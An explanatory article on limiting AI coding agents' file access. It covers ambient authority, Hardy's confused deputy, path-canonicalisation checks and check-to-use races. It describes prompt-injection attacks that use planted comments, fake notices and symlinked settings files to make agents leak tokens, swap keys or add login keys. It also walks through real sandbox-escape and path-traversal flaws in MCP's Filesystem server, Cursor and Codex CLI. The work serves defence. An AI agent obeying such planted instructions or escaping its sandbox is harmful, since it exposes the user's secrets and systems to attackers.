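# Zero ambient authority and permitted-folder limits on AI agents' file access

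## What is ambient authority, and why does it matter when an AI agent reads files?

Ambient authority is the permission a program has because of the account it runs under, without anyone having granted it for the task at hand. Almost every program on a personal computer works this way. A text editor opened to write a letter can also open the user's tax returns, photographs and private keys, which it doesn't need. Under zero ambient authority, a program can use only what someone explicitly gave it. For an AI agent that works on files, that usually means one folder.

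Computer scientists worked out an alternative to ambient authority in the 1960s and 1970s for shared computers, but mainstream operating systems still control file access mainly by user account. AI agents have made this a practical question again because they act with a person's permissions while reading text that strangers wrote, and that text can change what the agents do.

### Agents, harnesses and planted instructions

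A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. To turn a model into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that keeps the session transcript, passes it to the model, and carries out any tool call in the model's reply. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this cycle for coding agents, which write and repair software. The model outputs a tool's name and arguments, such as a request to read the file at a given path. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. A typical coding agent has four tools, one each for reading a file, writing a file, editing part of a file, and running a shell command. The shell tool is by far the broadest, because it can run anything the user could type at a terminal, including commands that use the network, read secrets or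 install other programs.

The harness therefore carries out every file operation, using its own permissions. Larger jobs may involve an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and directs other agents, called workers. One worker might run the tests while another edits the code. Unless someone sets up separate accounts, the orchestrator and workers all act under the same one.

The transcript mixes text that deserves different levels of trust. The user typed the request, and the agent's developer wrote its standing instructions. But anyone might have written a web page that the agent fetches, and any contributor to a shared code project can write a file in it. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such material and the agent follows them; an agent that does so is hijacked. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber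 Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the software to approve it for interview, and the model follows the sentence as an order instead of only assessing it.

Coding agents read untrusted text from many parts of a project. Bouras and colleagues list the project's README, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, reusable prompt files known as skills, source code comments, and command output. They also cite earlier tests in which the highest success rate for attacks on commercial coding editors was 84%.

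Developers cannot fix this the way they fixed SQL injection, a similar-looking flaw in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname. Developers prevent this by sending the surname to the database through a separate channel, a parameterised query, so that the database engine never runs it as a command. A language model has no such channel. As David C explains, it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prefer its user's instructions or by marking outside text as outside text, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate such attacks.

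If that is right, and no defence so far gives much reason to doubt it, a designer has to assume that some agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The damage then depends on the agent's reachable set, which is everything it can read, change or contact.

### How an operating system decides who may open a file

To open a file, a program sends the operating system a path and specifies whether to read or write. The operating system opens the file if its permissions allow that access for the account running the program. Saltzer and Schroeder's standard 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines an access control list as a list of the principals authorised to use an object. A principal is the entity given the authorisation, which on most machines means a user account.

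*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and simply open for anyone considered worthy. Its example is the Unix function for opening files, where the calling program presents no credential and the request either succeeds or fails. Nothing in the request identifies the task it serves. The definition at the start of this section instead emphasizes the account the program runs under. For files, the two definitions are equivalent, because the account supplies all its permissions at once and leaves the program nothing to choose.

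According to Miller and colleagues, permissions are set per account, coarse as that is, because each file has its own access control list naming the parties that may use it. Somebody must keep those names up to date. Programs start and stop too often for anyone to maintain a list of them, but people come and go slowly. Designers therefore attached permissions to people's accounts and let each program run under the account of whoever started it. An administrator can help by creating a separate account for one program, but two runs of that program on different tasks still share it.

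grith's *Zero Ambient Authority*, a statement of the principle by a company that sells access control for coding agents, argues that this arrangement was tolerable while programs did what their users had chosen them to do. That is a little generous to the past. The best-known failure of ambient authority involved a program that did exactly what its programmers had written.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an accident that had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

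Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which let it write files in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

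A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any file outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject anything in SYSX, but some people may legitimately write there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could reject BILL by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. Similar patches had already complicated the operating system's own rules. Each clause that let programs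 open more files made some safe program unsafe, and each restriction broke a legitimate one. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. The user supplied the name BILL, and the staff had given the compiler permission to write in SYSX because of the statistics file. The operating system combined the user's name with the staff's permission, which allowed an action that neither party had authorised. A program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues add that all of the compiler's access was legitimate. It used that access for the wrong purpose, so an audit of its permissions would have found nothing wrong.

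Tymshare's engineers first added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using. This fixed the compiler's problem, but other programs needed more than two authorities, and permissions unrelated to files needed another mechanism.

### Capabilities and least privilege

Hardy's preferred remedy was to send a resource's name and the permission to use it together, in an unforgeable reference called a capability. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the term to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT designed a hypothetical supervisor for computers that run many people's programs at once. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it without changing it.

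With capabilities, the compiler's staff give it a reference to the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output gives it a reference to the file that should receive that output. The compiler writes to each file through its reference, so the operating system has no names to interpret. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no reference to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name, BILL, doesn't provide one. A handle to an already opened folder works in much the same way on present-day systems.

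Miller and colleagues distinguish this idea from a looser version. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a certain object. Suppose a program holds several such tickets and receives file names from somebody else. If it tries every ticket until one opens the file, it is back in the compiler's position. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse this way, but the programmer still has to keep track of what each ticket is for. When the name and the permission are inseparable, an outsider can no longer name a file that he may not use and have the deputy open it for him.

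Capabilities also make it practical to follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of permissions that the job needs. Miller and colleagues point out that the system must therefore be able to limit both what it grants access to, such as a single file, and who receives that access, such as a single run of a program. Account-based permissions can limit access to a single file, but they can't grant it to only a single run, because the operating system's lists contain only accounts.

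### Why an agent is a worse deputy than a compiler

A coding agent fits Hardy's description closely. The harness has the user's permissions, and the model chooses which paths the harness uses them on. If an attacker's text influences that choice, the attacker has in effect supplied the file name while the user's account supplied the permission. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces prompt injection and other misuse of tools to the same cause. It argues that agents exercise real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated, and that explicit constraints should determine that authority instead.

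An AI agent differs from Hardy's compiler in a way that limits what capabilities can achieve. The compiler was ordinary code, so a programmer could make sure that it never mixed up two references it was given. Nobody can do that for a language model, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". If a model has one capability for the user's source code and another for a public web page, an instruction on the page can still cause it to use the first for the benefit of whoever wrote the instruction. Capabilities therefore do little to prevent confusion in agents. Their main benefit is least privilege, which limits what a confused agent can do.

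So the limit has to be enforced outside the model, by a harness or an operating system that can refuse a request whatever the transcript contains. An instruction to stay in one folder is more text in the transcript, and other text can contradict it. In *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, which presents his own framework, Peilivanidis (2026) argues that natural-language instructions cannot enforce a security boundary.

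Most such limits are only partly capability systems. CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, keeps a table of permissions for each agent and checks every tool call against it, but the model still refers to files by typing their paths. The file's name and the permission to use it therefore arrive separately, and the check has to match them correctly. Limiting an agent on an ordinary laptop means adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms. Hardy, whose company had built an operating system on capabilities from the ground up, warned that such additions sometimes brought more of the drawbacks of both than the benefits.

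### One function in one file

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rewrite one function in a file called utils.ts. This example, from grith, shows the gap between what a task needs and what the account allows. The agent has to read and change that file. It probably also has to read a few others that call the function, and it may have to run the project's tests. It needs no network access of its own, although the harness must be able to reach the model.

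| | What the task needs | What the account allows | What an injected instruction gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | utils.ts and the files that use the function | Every file the developer can open: other projects, login keys, cloud access tokens, browser cookies | Secrets that open other systems |
| Writing | utils.ts | Every file the developer can change | Damage to unrelated work, or altered settings that other programs later load |
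| Commands | The project's tests | Any program the developer can run | New software, or a rewritten project history |
| Network | Nothing | Any address the machine can reach | A way to send the secrets out |

Suppose one of the files that use the function contains a planted comment instructing the agent to send the developer's cloud token to an outside address. Under ambient authority, the harness can read the token file because it runs under the developer's account, and the operating system lets that account read the developer's files. The network request goes out under the same account. As grith observes, the logs then show only the developer's account, so an investigator cannot easily tell the agent's actions from the person's.

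If the agent's tools can reach only the project folder, the planted comment can still hijack the agent, but the request for the token will fail however often the agent tries, because the token lies outside the folder. Any access in the third column that the second column does not need helped only the attacker, so the developer loses nothing on this task by removing it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that most current agents receive a tool's full set of permissions, such as access to the whole file system, when a few project files would be enough.

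Limiting an agent to a folder does not protect the files inside it, however. Bouras and colleagues describe an attack in which a project's test output contains a fake maintenance notice with a request to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. The attacker knows the new key and can use it to forge login tokens. The file is inside the project and would not be on any list of forbidden files, so an agent with permission to edit the source code can make the change. In the one-function task, a tighter grant that let the agent write only utils.ts would have blocked the change.

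### What narrow grants cost

The usual objection to folder limits is that agents are useful because they can find what they need on their own. A bug in one file may be caused by a library elsewhere on the disk, and an agent that cannot read that library will not find the cause. If the harness asks the user to approve each exception, the user will soon be approving dozens of requests an hour without reading them, and the limits will no longer provide real protection.

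The field's own standard gives this objection some weight. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that we must judge access control partly by how well it lets people grant the rights they need to cooperate while keeping dangerous rights from spreading. A limit that stops the work fails that test. But the objection assumes that somebody must approve each action separately, which is not how most people would want to grant permissions. A user can name a folder once, at the start, and the agent can then read and write inside it without asking. A harness can also work out which permissions each task needs and let them expire when the task ends. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends deriving permissions from the task in this way, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test cannot also alter the system that builds and releases the software.

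grith's reply is more ambitious. It proposes that software evaluate every action automatically and leave only the doubtful ones for the user to review in a batch. The company offers no measurements of how many doubtful cases there would be, and an agent waiting for the batch may be stuck. Its product also scores each action by context, which reintroduces a judgement that could go wrong where a fixed grant would simply apply.

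Bouras and colleagues ran a small test of CapScope, which limits the files and commands that AI agents can use. A separate model call sees only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness fixes this prediction as an upper limit before any agent reads a file's contents, so that planted text cannot widen it, and then gives each agent a part of that access. The test used five small Python bugs, with an instruction planted in one of five places, and compared CapScope with three other arrangements over 300 runs in all.

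Under ambient authority, the agents followed the planted instruction in 47 of 75 runs and repaired the bug in 72. A general list of forbidden paths and commands made almost no difference, with attacks succeeding in 46 runs. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced that number to 33. CapScope, which gives each agent separate grants, reduced it to 3, and the agents still repaired the bug in 68 runs. Only two of the seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction had left out a necessary permission. The larger drawback was that runs took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 under ambient authority, partly because hijacked agents kept repeating requests that the harness had blocked.

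These results suggest that narrow grants need not make agents useless, but the researchers were testing their own system, with one model, on bugs much simpler than most real work. In a large reorganisation of a program, the prediction would be more likely to leave something out. No human took part, so the experiment didn't test whether users tire of prompts. Every planted instruction targeted something inside the project, so the experiment also didn't measure how well a plain folder limit protects keys and tokens elsewhere on the disk. The argument that it protects them rests on how the limit works. If it holds, the agent can't reach a file outside the folder, however persuasive the planted text is.

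Granting access to a larger folder therefore means fewer interruptions but more exposure. A developer who grants the whole home directory will rarely see a request for more, but exposes nearly everything in the table above. One who grants a single source file may have to respond to requests several times an hour. A project folder is a compromise between the two, and a practical one because most developers already keep each project's files together.

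## How does a tool decide whether a path lies inside its permitted folder?

A model requests a file by giving its path as text, and a tool limited to one folder has to determine from that text whether the file is inside. The tool usually does this with a path-root allowlist, which is a list of permitted folders, called roots. It accepts a request only if the path lies inside one of them. This check is harder than it sounds because many different paths can lead to the same file, and the operating system determines where each one leads. If the check interprets a path differently from the operating system, it may approve a file outside the root, a mistake called path traversal.

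### The check, step by step

An absolute path such as /work/app/src/main.ts names every folder from the top of the file system down to the file. A relative path such as src/main.ts starts from whatever folder the program is working in. Either kind may contain "..", which means the folder above, or pass through a symbolic link, which is an entry in a folder that redirects to another path. The operating system follows such links automatically, without notifying the program that opened the file.

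A sound check goes like this:

1. Refuse an empty path, or one that contains a null byte. Some system functions treat a null byte as the end of the text, so the check and the file system could end up reading different paths.
2. Make the path absolute by joining it to a base folder that the harness fixed beforehand.
3. Work through the path from left to right, replacing each symbolic link with its target and applying each ".." where it occurs. The result is the canonical path.
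4. Find the canonical path of the root in the same way.
5. Split both paths at the slashes and accept the request only if the file's path begins with all of the root's components, in order.
6. Open the canonical path, and not the text that the model typed.

Let the canonical root be the sequence of components R = (r₁, …, rₘ) and the canonical path be P = (p₁, …, pₙ). P lies inside R exactly when n ≥ m and pᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m. If there are several roots, P must lie inside at least one of them. A program that compares text can get the same answer by accepting a path only if it equals the root or starts with the root followed by a slash.

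The slash after the root's path matters because a file outside the root can have a path that starts with the same characters. The root /work/app has the components (work, app), and the file /work/app-old/keys.txt has the components (work, app-old, keys.txt). The second components differ, so the file is outside the root, even though both paths start with "/work/app".

The order in which step 3 handles links and ".." also matters. Suppose that /work/app/lib is a link to /srv/shared/lib, and the model requests /work/app/lib/../config.json. A program that treats ".." as text will cancel it against "lib" and get /work/app/config.json, which is inside the root. A Unix-like operating system follows the link first, goes up one folder from /srv/shared/lib, and opens /srv/shared/config.json.

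Forgetting step 4 usually causes the opposite error, where the tool refuses files it should allow. On a Mac, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a tool that resolved requested paths but not a root under /tmp would refuse every file in that root.

The table compares three checks for the root /work/app. The first tests only whether the path's text starts with the root's text. The second resolves each ".." using only the path's text and compares whole components, but doesn't follow links. The third is the full procedure.

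| Requested path | Where it leads | String prefix | After removing ".." | Full canonical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /work/app/src/main.ts | An ordinary file in the project | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| /work/app/../../home/ana/keys.txt | /home/ana/keys.txt | Accept (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/app-old/keys.txt | A neighbouring folder | Accept (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/app/docs/notes.md, where docs is a link to /home/ana/private | /home/ana/private/notes.md | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Refuse |
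| /work/app/lib/../config.json, where lib is a link to /srv/shared/lib | /srv/shared/config.json | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Refuse |
| /work/current/src/main.ts, where current is a link to /work/app | An ordinary file in the project | Refuse (wrong) | Refuse (wrong) | Accept |
| /work/app/copy.txt, a hard link to a file in /home/ana | The same file as the one in /home/ana | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) | Accept (wrong) |

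The hard link in the last row gets past all three checks. A hard link is a second name for a file, equal to the first, so there is no redirection to resolve and the canonical path lies inside the root. An attacker can't plant one by publishing a Git repository, because Git stores symbolic links but not hard links. But a program already running under the user's account can create a hard link to most files on the same disk volume. The operating system counts each file's names, so a tool could refuse any file with more than one. The agent would then lose access to library files that some package managers share between projects through hard links.

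The tool also has to report refusals to the model in a form it can use. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research harness that resolves each path and rejects any that leads outside the project, including through links. It returns the error to the model as an ordinary tool result, so the session continues and the model can try a different path.

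### New files and alternative spellings

Agents often create files, and a tool cannot look up the canonical path of a file that does not exist yet. It can instead find the deepest existing folder on the requested path, resolve that folder's canonical path, add the remaining names and compare the result with the permitted folder. One file server in the Glama directory of tools for AI agents works this way.

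Dangling links, which are symbolic links whose targets do not exist, are hard to check. When a program tries to resolve one, the operating system reports that there is no such file, just as it would for a new file. But writing through the link may create a file at the target, which could be outside the permitted folder. The file tool described in Docker's *Filesystem Tool* therefore refuses dangling links whenever a user has set folder limits, even when the link is one of the parent folders. Without those limits, absolute paths and ".." can reach anything the agent's process can.

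Letter case also matters, because Windows and macOS normally treat Main.ts and main.ts as the same file, while Linux treats them as two. An allowlist that compares paths too strictly will sometimes refuse a legitimate file, which is annoying but safe. Ignoring case on Linux is dangerous, because a grant for /work/app then also opens the separate folder /work/App. The comparison has to follow the rules of the file system it protects. For this reason, all2md, a document converter that agents can call, normalises case in canonical paths on Windows.

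Unicode causes the same trouble with accented letters. A computer can store "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on screen. Generally, macOS treats the two forms as the same name, while Linux treats them as different names. A tool can avoid comparing names by asking the operating system for the identity number of each folder above the file and checking whether any of them matches the permitted folder's number.

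For a list of forbidden paths, the risks are reversed, and a comparison that is too strict lets an alternative spelling through. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, required human approval before the agent could change certain sensitive files. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64108*, quirks in how Windows's NTFS file system reads paths allowed a hijacked agent to overwrite those files without approval. (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of security flaws.) Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64107* describes a related flaw in which Cursor caught disguised paths written with forward slashes but missed the same trick with backslashes. Cursor fixed both in version 2.0. A forbidden list has to cover every spelling of every protected file, whereas a check against an allowlist only has to recognise the permitted root.

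### Two flaws in Anthropic's Filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A client inside the application sends requests to servers, which are programs that offer tools. Anthropic's Filesystem server offers tools for listing, reading and writing files, and the user gives it a list of allowed directories when it starts. In March 2025, Beber, who worked at the security company Cymulate, found two ways to bypass that list and later reported them in *EscapeRoute*.

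In CVE-2025-53110, the third row of the table, the server made each path absolute and removed "..", then tested whether the result started with the path of an allowed directory. With /private/tmp/allow_dir as the allowed directory, it also accepted /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials. An attacker who could direct the agent's tools could therefore list, read and write files in any neighbouring folder whose name starts with the allowed directory's name. Developers do keep such folders side by side, with names like "app" and "app-backup".

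CVE-2025-53109 was much wider and had a subtler cause. The server resolved symbolic links, compared the target with the allowed directories, and raised an error if the target was outside them. That code was correct apart from the prefix comparison. But the error handler had been written for new files, and it treated every error as a sign that the file did not exist yet. So it checked the folder containing the link, found that this folder was allowed, and approved the link's own path even though the target was outside.

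Such a link could give an attacker access to any file that the server's account could open. Beber also used a file write to run code, by writing to a folder whose contents macOS runs when the user logs in; his harmless demonstration opened the Calculator. The attack needed a link in the right place, which the attacker could create with write access to the allowed directory or by using the first flaw. After Claude accessed a folder in one of Beber's tests, it compared the folder with its list of allowed directories and said the mismatch might be a security vulnerability.

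Anthropic released a patched version, 2025.7.1, on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report. Under the older numbering scheme, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 as the fixed version and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.3, so 2025.7.1 is the safer version to look for. These public records include advice to upgrade but no description of the new code. The current server normalises the requested path before comparing it, using a dedicated function. A function of the same name in another server, also listed on Glama, normalises both the path and the allowed directories, and refuses null bytes. To close the first hole, a server has to require a separator after the root's name. To close the second, it has to treat a path as a new file only when the operating system reports that nothing is there, and end the request on any other error.

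Cursor made nearly the same mistake. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, described two flaws in the editor, one of them in how it handled links. Before writing a file, Cursor resolved the path to check that it stayed inside the project. If resolution failed, Cursor used the link's own path instead, which was always inside the project. Resolution could fail because the target did not exist or because a folder on the way was unreadable. A hijacked agent could cause either condition and then overwrite the helper program that confined Cursor's terminal commands, so that later commands ran unconfined. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.

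Both programs had a reasonable check for links, but the code that ran when the check failed undid its protection. Testing only valid paths and obvious escapes would probably have missed both flaws. Developers also have to test paths that can't be resolved, which the tool should refuse by default.

### What "roots" mean in the Model Context Protocol

MCP has a similar feature called roots, but it is much weaker than the limit described so far. An MCP client can send a server a list of folders that the client considers relevant. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025), the November 2025 revision, described roots as defining the boundaries of where servers can operate. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, drops that wording. It calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol does not make servers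 stay inside them.

The new wording removed no protection, because roots had never provided any. A guide from the Model Context Protocol (2024) project already explained that roots were a way for clients and servers to coordinate, not a security boundary. It said servers "SHOULD" respect them, which in technical standards is a recommendation, whereas "MUST" is a requirement. According to the official TypeScript toolkit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, the server still accesses the file system with its own permissions and the toolkit never enforces the list of roots on either side, so a server that ignores its roots keeps all its ambient authority.

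An individual server can still choose to enforce the list, and the Filesystem server does. According to a copy of its manual published by Archestra, roots sent by the client completely replace the allowed directories the user set when starting the server. The manual recommends this method. It is convenient when a user switches projects, but the client may replace a folder the user carefully configured with others.

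The protocol's maintainers have deprecated roots, so new software should not adopt them. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argued that few clients or servers used roots and that they had little value because servers were free to ignore them. The list of roots also showed servers the layout of the user's files, which a malicious server could exploit. The earliest date for a revision without roots is 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

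The suggested replacements include server configuration and tool parameters, which differ greatly in security. The user or an administrator writes the configuration before the session starts, while the model normally fills in tool parameters during the session, when it may already have read an attacker's text. A parameter is a fine way to choose the server's working folder, provided that something else fixes the outer limit. The Model Context Protocol project's official Python toolkit has a helper function that separates the outer limit from the choice of path within it. The developer supplies a base folder, and the function refuses any further part that is an absolute path and returns the joined path only if it resolves to a location within the base.

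### GhostApproval and the name in the dialog

As a second safeguard, many coding assistants show the user each change and ask for approval. On 8 July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, research on how symbolic links undermine this safeguard. The attacker prepares a code repository in which an apparent settings file is a link to a sensitive file elsewhere, such as the list of keys that allow login to the developer's machine. The project's README contains an instruction to change the settings. If the assistant follows the instruction and the link, it adds the attacker's key to that list, and the attacker can log in.

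In August 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) had already recorded the same underlying mistake in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, which followed links out of its permitted folder. Wiz found variations of it in all six assistants it tested, and examined what each user saw.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0; CVE-2026-12958 |
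| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | Fixed on 22 May; CVE under consideration |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report on 23 June; no further update |
| Augment | No request for approval, for reads or writes | Acknowledged the report on 24 February; no further update |
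| Claude Code | A permission prompt with the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model; now shows a warning |

In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the buttons could only reverse a change that had already taken effect, and an attacker might log in before the user pressed one. Antigravity, Cursor and Claude Code waited for the user's answer, but their prompts showed the wrong filename. In one test, Claude Code's reasoning correctly identified the target as a shell configuration file, but the prompt mentioned only project_settings.json. The harness had built the prompt from the requested path, so the user never saw what the model had found.

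Anthropic did not accept that this was a vulnerability. It told Wiz that users must confirm they trust a directory before starting Claude Code in it. The user in this scenario had done that and had also approved the edit, so Anthropic considered the case outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is designed to resist. This position has some merit, because a developer who trusts a repository will usually run its tests and build scripts, and a malicious script could change the same sensitive file without any link.

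Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the approval prompt names a project file but the tool writes to the list of login keys, the user has not approved that write. Wiz did not claim to have the definitive answer, but it pointed out that Amazon, Google and Cursor had all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it.

I think Wiz has the stronger argument, although scripts complicate it. A user who reads each command before approving it can decline to run an unfamiliar script, but careful reading doesn't help when the prompt itself names the wrong file. Trusting a folder also most naturally means trusting its contents, which don't include the target of a link that points outside it.

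The dates are also in dispute. Wiz observed that current versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.173, resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July 2026 Anthropic told Wiz that an internal review had led it to ship this warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as the affected one, and it published Anthropic's statement without explaining the difference. Perhaps the early warning did not cover the case that Wiz tried.

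Wiz recommends that assistants resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn clearly when the real target is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. Wiz sells software that detects this kind of attack, but following its advice doesn't require buying that software. The first two measures need only the canonical path that a sound check has already computed.

Cato and Wiz both connect their findings to CVE-2026-50549, so Cursor's entry in the table needs a qualification. MITRE's official record, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), does not name a finder. Its description matches Cato's finding, in which path resolution fails, Cursor falls back on the link's path, and it writes the file without approval. In Wiz's account, however, the user clicks Accept on a change shown under the wrong name. Cato reported its flaw on 19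 February 2026 and Wiz reported its own on 27 February, so Cursor may have handled the two reports together. They also date the fix differently, with Wiz's timeline putting it on 5 June and Ravia giving 2 April as the release date of version 3.0.

### Who sets the root?

Every check so far assumes the root is already set. If the model can choose the root, even a perfect path comparison offers no protection, because a hijacked agent can pick any folder it wants.

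Codex CLI runs the agent's commands in a sandbox that allows writing only within a certain folder. The model can specify each command's working directory, the folder from which its relative paths start. According to *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat that directory as the sandbox's writable root, even when it lay outside the folder where the user had started the session. A hijacked agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission to. The sandbox's separate block on network access still worked.

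Codex version 0.39.0 fixed the flaw. The sandbox now takes its boundary from the folder where the user started the session, and Codex resolves and validates that boundary. Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, according to OpenAI's advisory as reproduced by GitLab.

Five months after NVD published that entry in September 2025, Cato reported the same design error in Cursor, as the other DuneSlide flaw. Cursor 2.x ran terminal commands in a sandbox without asking for approval, partly to spare users constant prompts. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory, which was normally the project folder. If the model supplied a different directory, Cursor added it to the list of writable folders without checking it. As with the link flaw, an attacker could use this to overwrite the helper program that enforced the sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* confirms the cause and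 lists versions before 3.0 as affected.

Ravia points out that a remote attacker can't normally control a program's working directory, so programmers had little reason to treat it as hostile input. Prompt injection changes that, because a poisoned web page or a message from a connected service can influence any argument the model fills in.

Cursor at first rejected Cato's report because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was a standard integration. Cato escalated the case three days later, and Cursor's security team reopened it. In the initial rejection, Cursor treated the source of the malicious text as something the user had chosen to trust, as Anthropic did in its reply to Wiz. But a user who connects a task-tracking service has agreed to read its contents, and anyone who can write there can supply text to the agent.

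The model can safely choose a working directory as long as the harness checks that choice against a root the user set before the agent read anything. But the user can still set the root badly. An example configuration in Docker's documentation allows the working directory and the user's whole home folder, except for two credential folders inside it. A path check using that configuration would allow access to everything else in the home folder.

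## Can the file change between the check and its use?

The file can change between the check and its use, even when the check is correct. The procedure in the previous section ends by opening the canonical path, which contains no links or "..". But the path is only text, so when the tool opens it, the operating system looks up every name in it again and follows any links it finds. If another program has replaced one of the folders with a symbolic link in the meantime, the tool opens a file that it never checked. Programmers call this a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

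Suppose the root is /work/app and the model requests /work/app/docs/notes.md.

| Step | What the tool does | What another program does | What "docs" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path, finds it inside the root and approves it | | An ordinary folder |
| 2 | | Moves "docs" away and puts a link to /home/ana/private in its place | A link |
| 3 | Opens the approved path, and the operating system follows the link | | A link |
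| 4 | Returns /home/ana/private/notes.md to the model | Puts the old folder back | An ordinary folder |

The gap between steps 1 and 3 may last only microseconds, but an attacker's program can swap the folder back and forth thousands of times, and only one swap needs to fall within the gap. Checking the path again just before opening it shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

To win the race, an attacker has to change the folder while the tool is working. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article about the programming language Go, accepts that checking a path beforehand can be enough when attackers have no access to the local file system. An agent with only a few file tools, none of which can create links, may come close to meeting that condition. An agent that can run programs does not, because if it is hijacked, it can start a program that keeps swapping the folder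 in the background after the command has returned. It can then time its request for the file tool to read through that folder.

If the agent's programs run under the user's account without limits, they can open the private file directly, so the agent doesn't need a race. The race matters when the harness confines the programs but runs its own file tool with the user's full permissions. A confined program can create a link to a file it can't read, because creating a link requires no permission to the target. The file tool then reads the target on the program's behalf, which makes the tool a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

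### Keeping the folder open

The remedy is for the harness to open the root folder once, before the agent has read anything, and keep the handle instead of looking the folder up by name again. For each request, it gives the operating system this handle and a path relative to it. The operating system resolves the path and opens the file in a single operation, which fails if the path would leave the folder. The tool then reads or writes through the file's handle and doesn't use the name again.

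A folder handle used this way is a capability, and it stays attached to the folder itself. If another program renames /work/app and puts a link in its place, the handle still leads to the original folder.

However, a folder handle alone does not keep access inside the folder. Unix systems have long had a function called openat, which opens a path relative to a folder handle. Go's developers noted when they proposed a safer version that openat by default still accepts absolute paths and follows ".." and symbolic links out of the folder. Keeping access inside the folder requires blocking these exits during the lookup.

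### Linux's openat2

Linux 5.6 added openat2, a function that can enforce a folder limit as it opens a file. The calling program supplies a folder handle, a path and a set of flags. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH makes the call fail if any part of the lookup is not below the folder. The call still follows relative links and ".." that stay inside, but it refuses every absolute link, even one whose target is in the folder, so a few legitimate projects will run into errors.

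If another program moves a folder during the lookup, the kernel (the core of the operating system) may be unable to confirm that a ".." stayed inside the root. The call then fails with an error that lets the caller try again. An attacker who keeps moving folders can therefore stop the tool from working, but can't make it open a file through a path that leaves the root.

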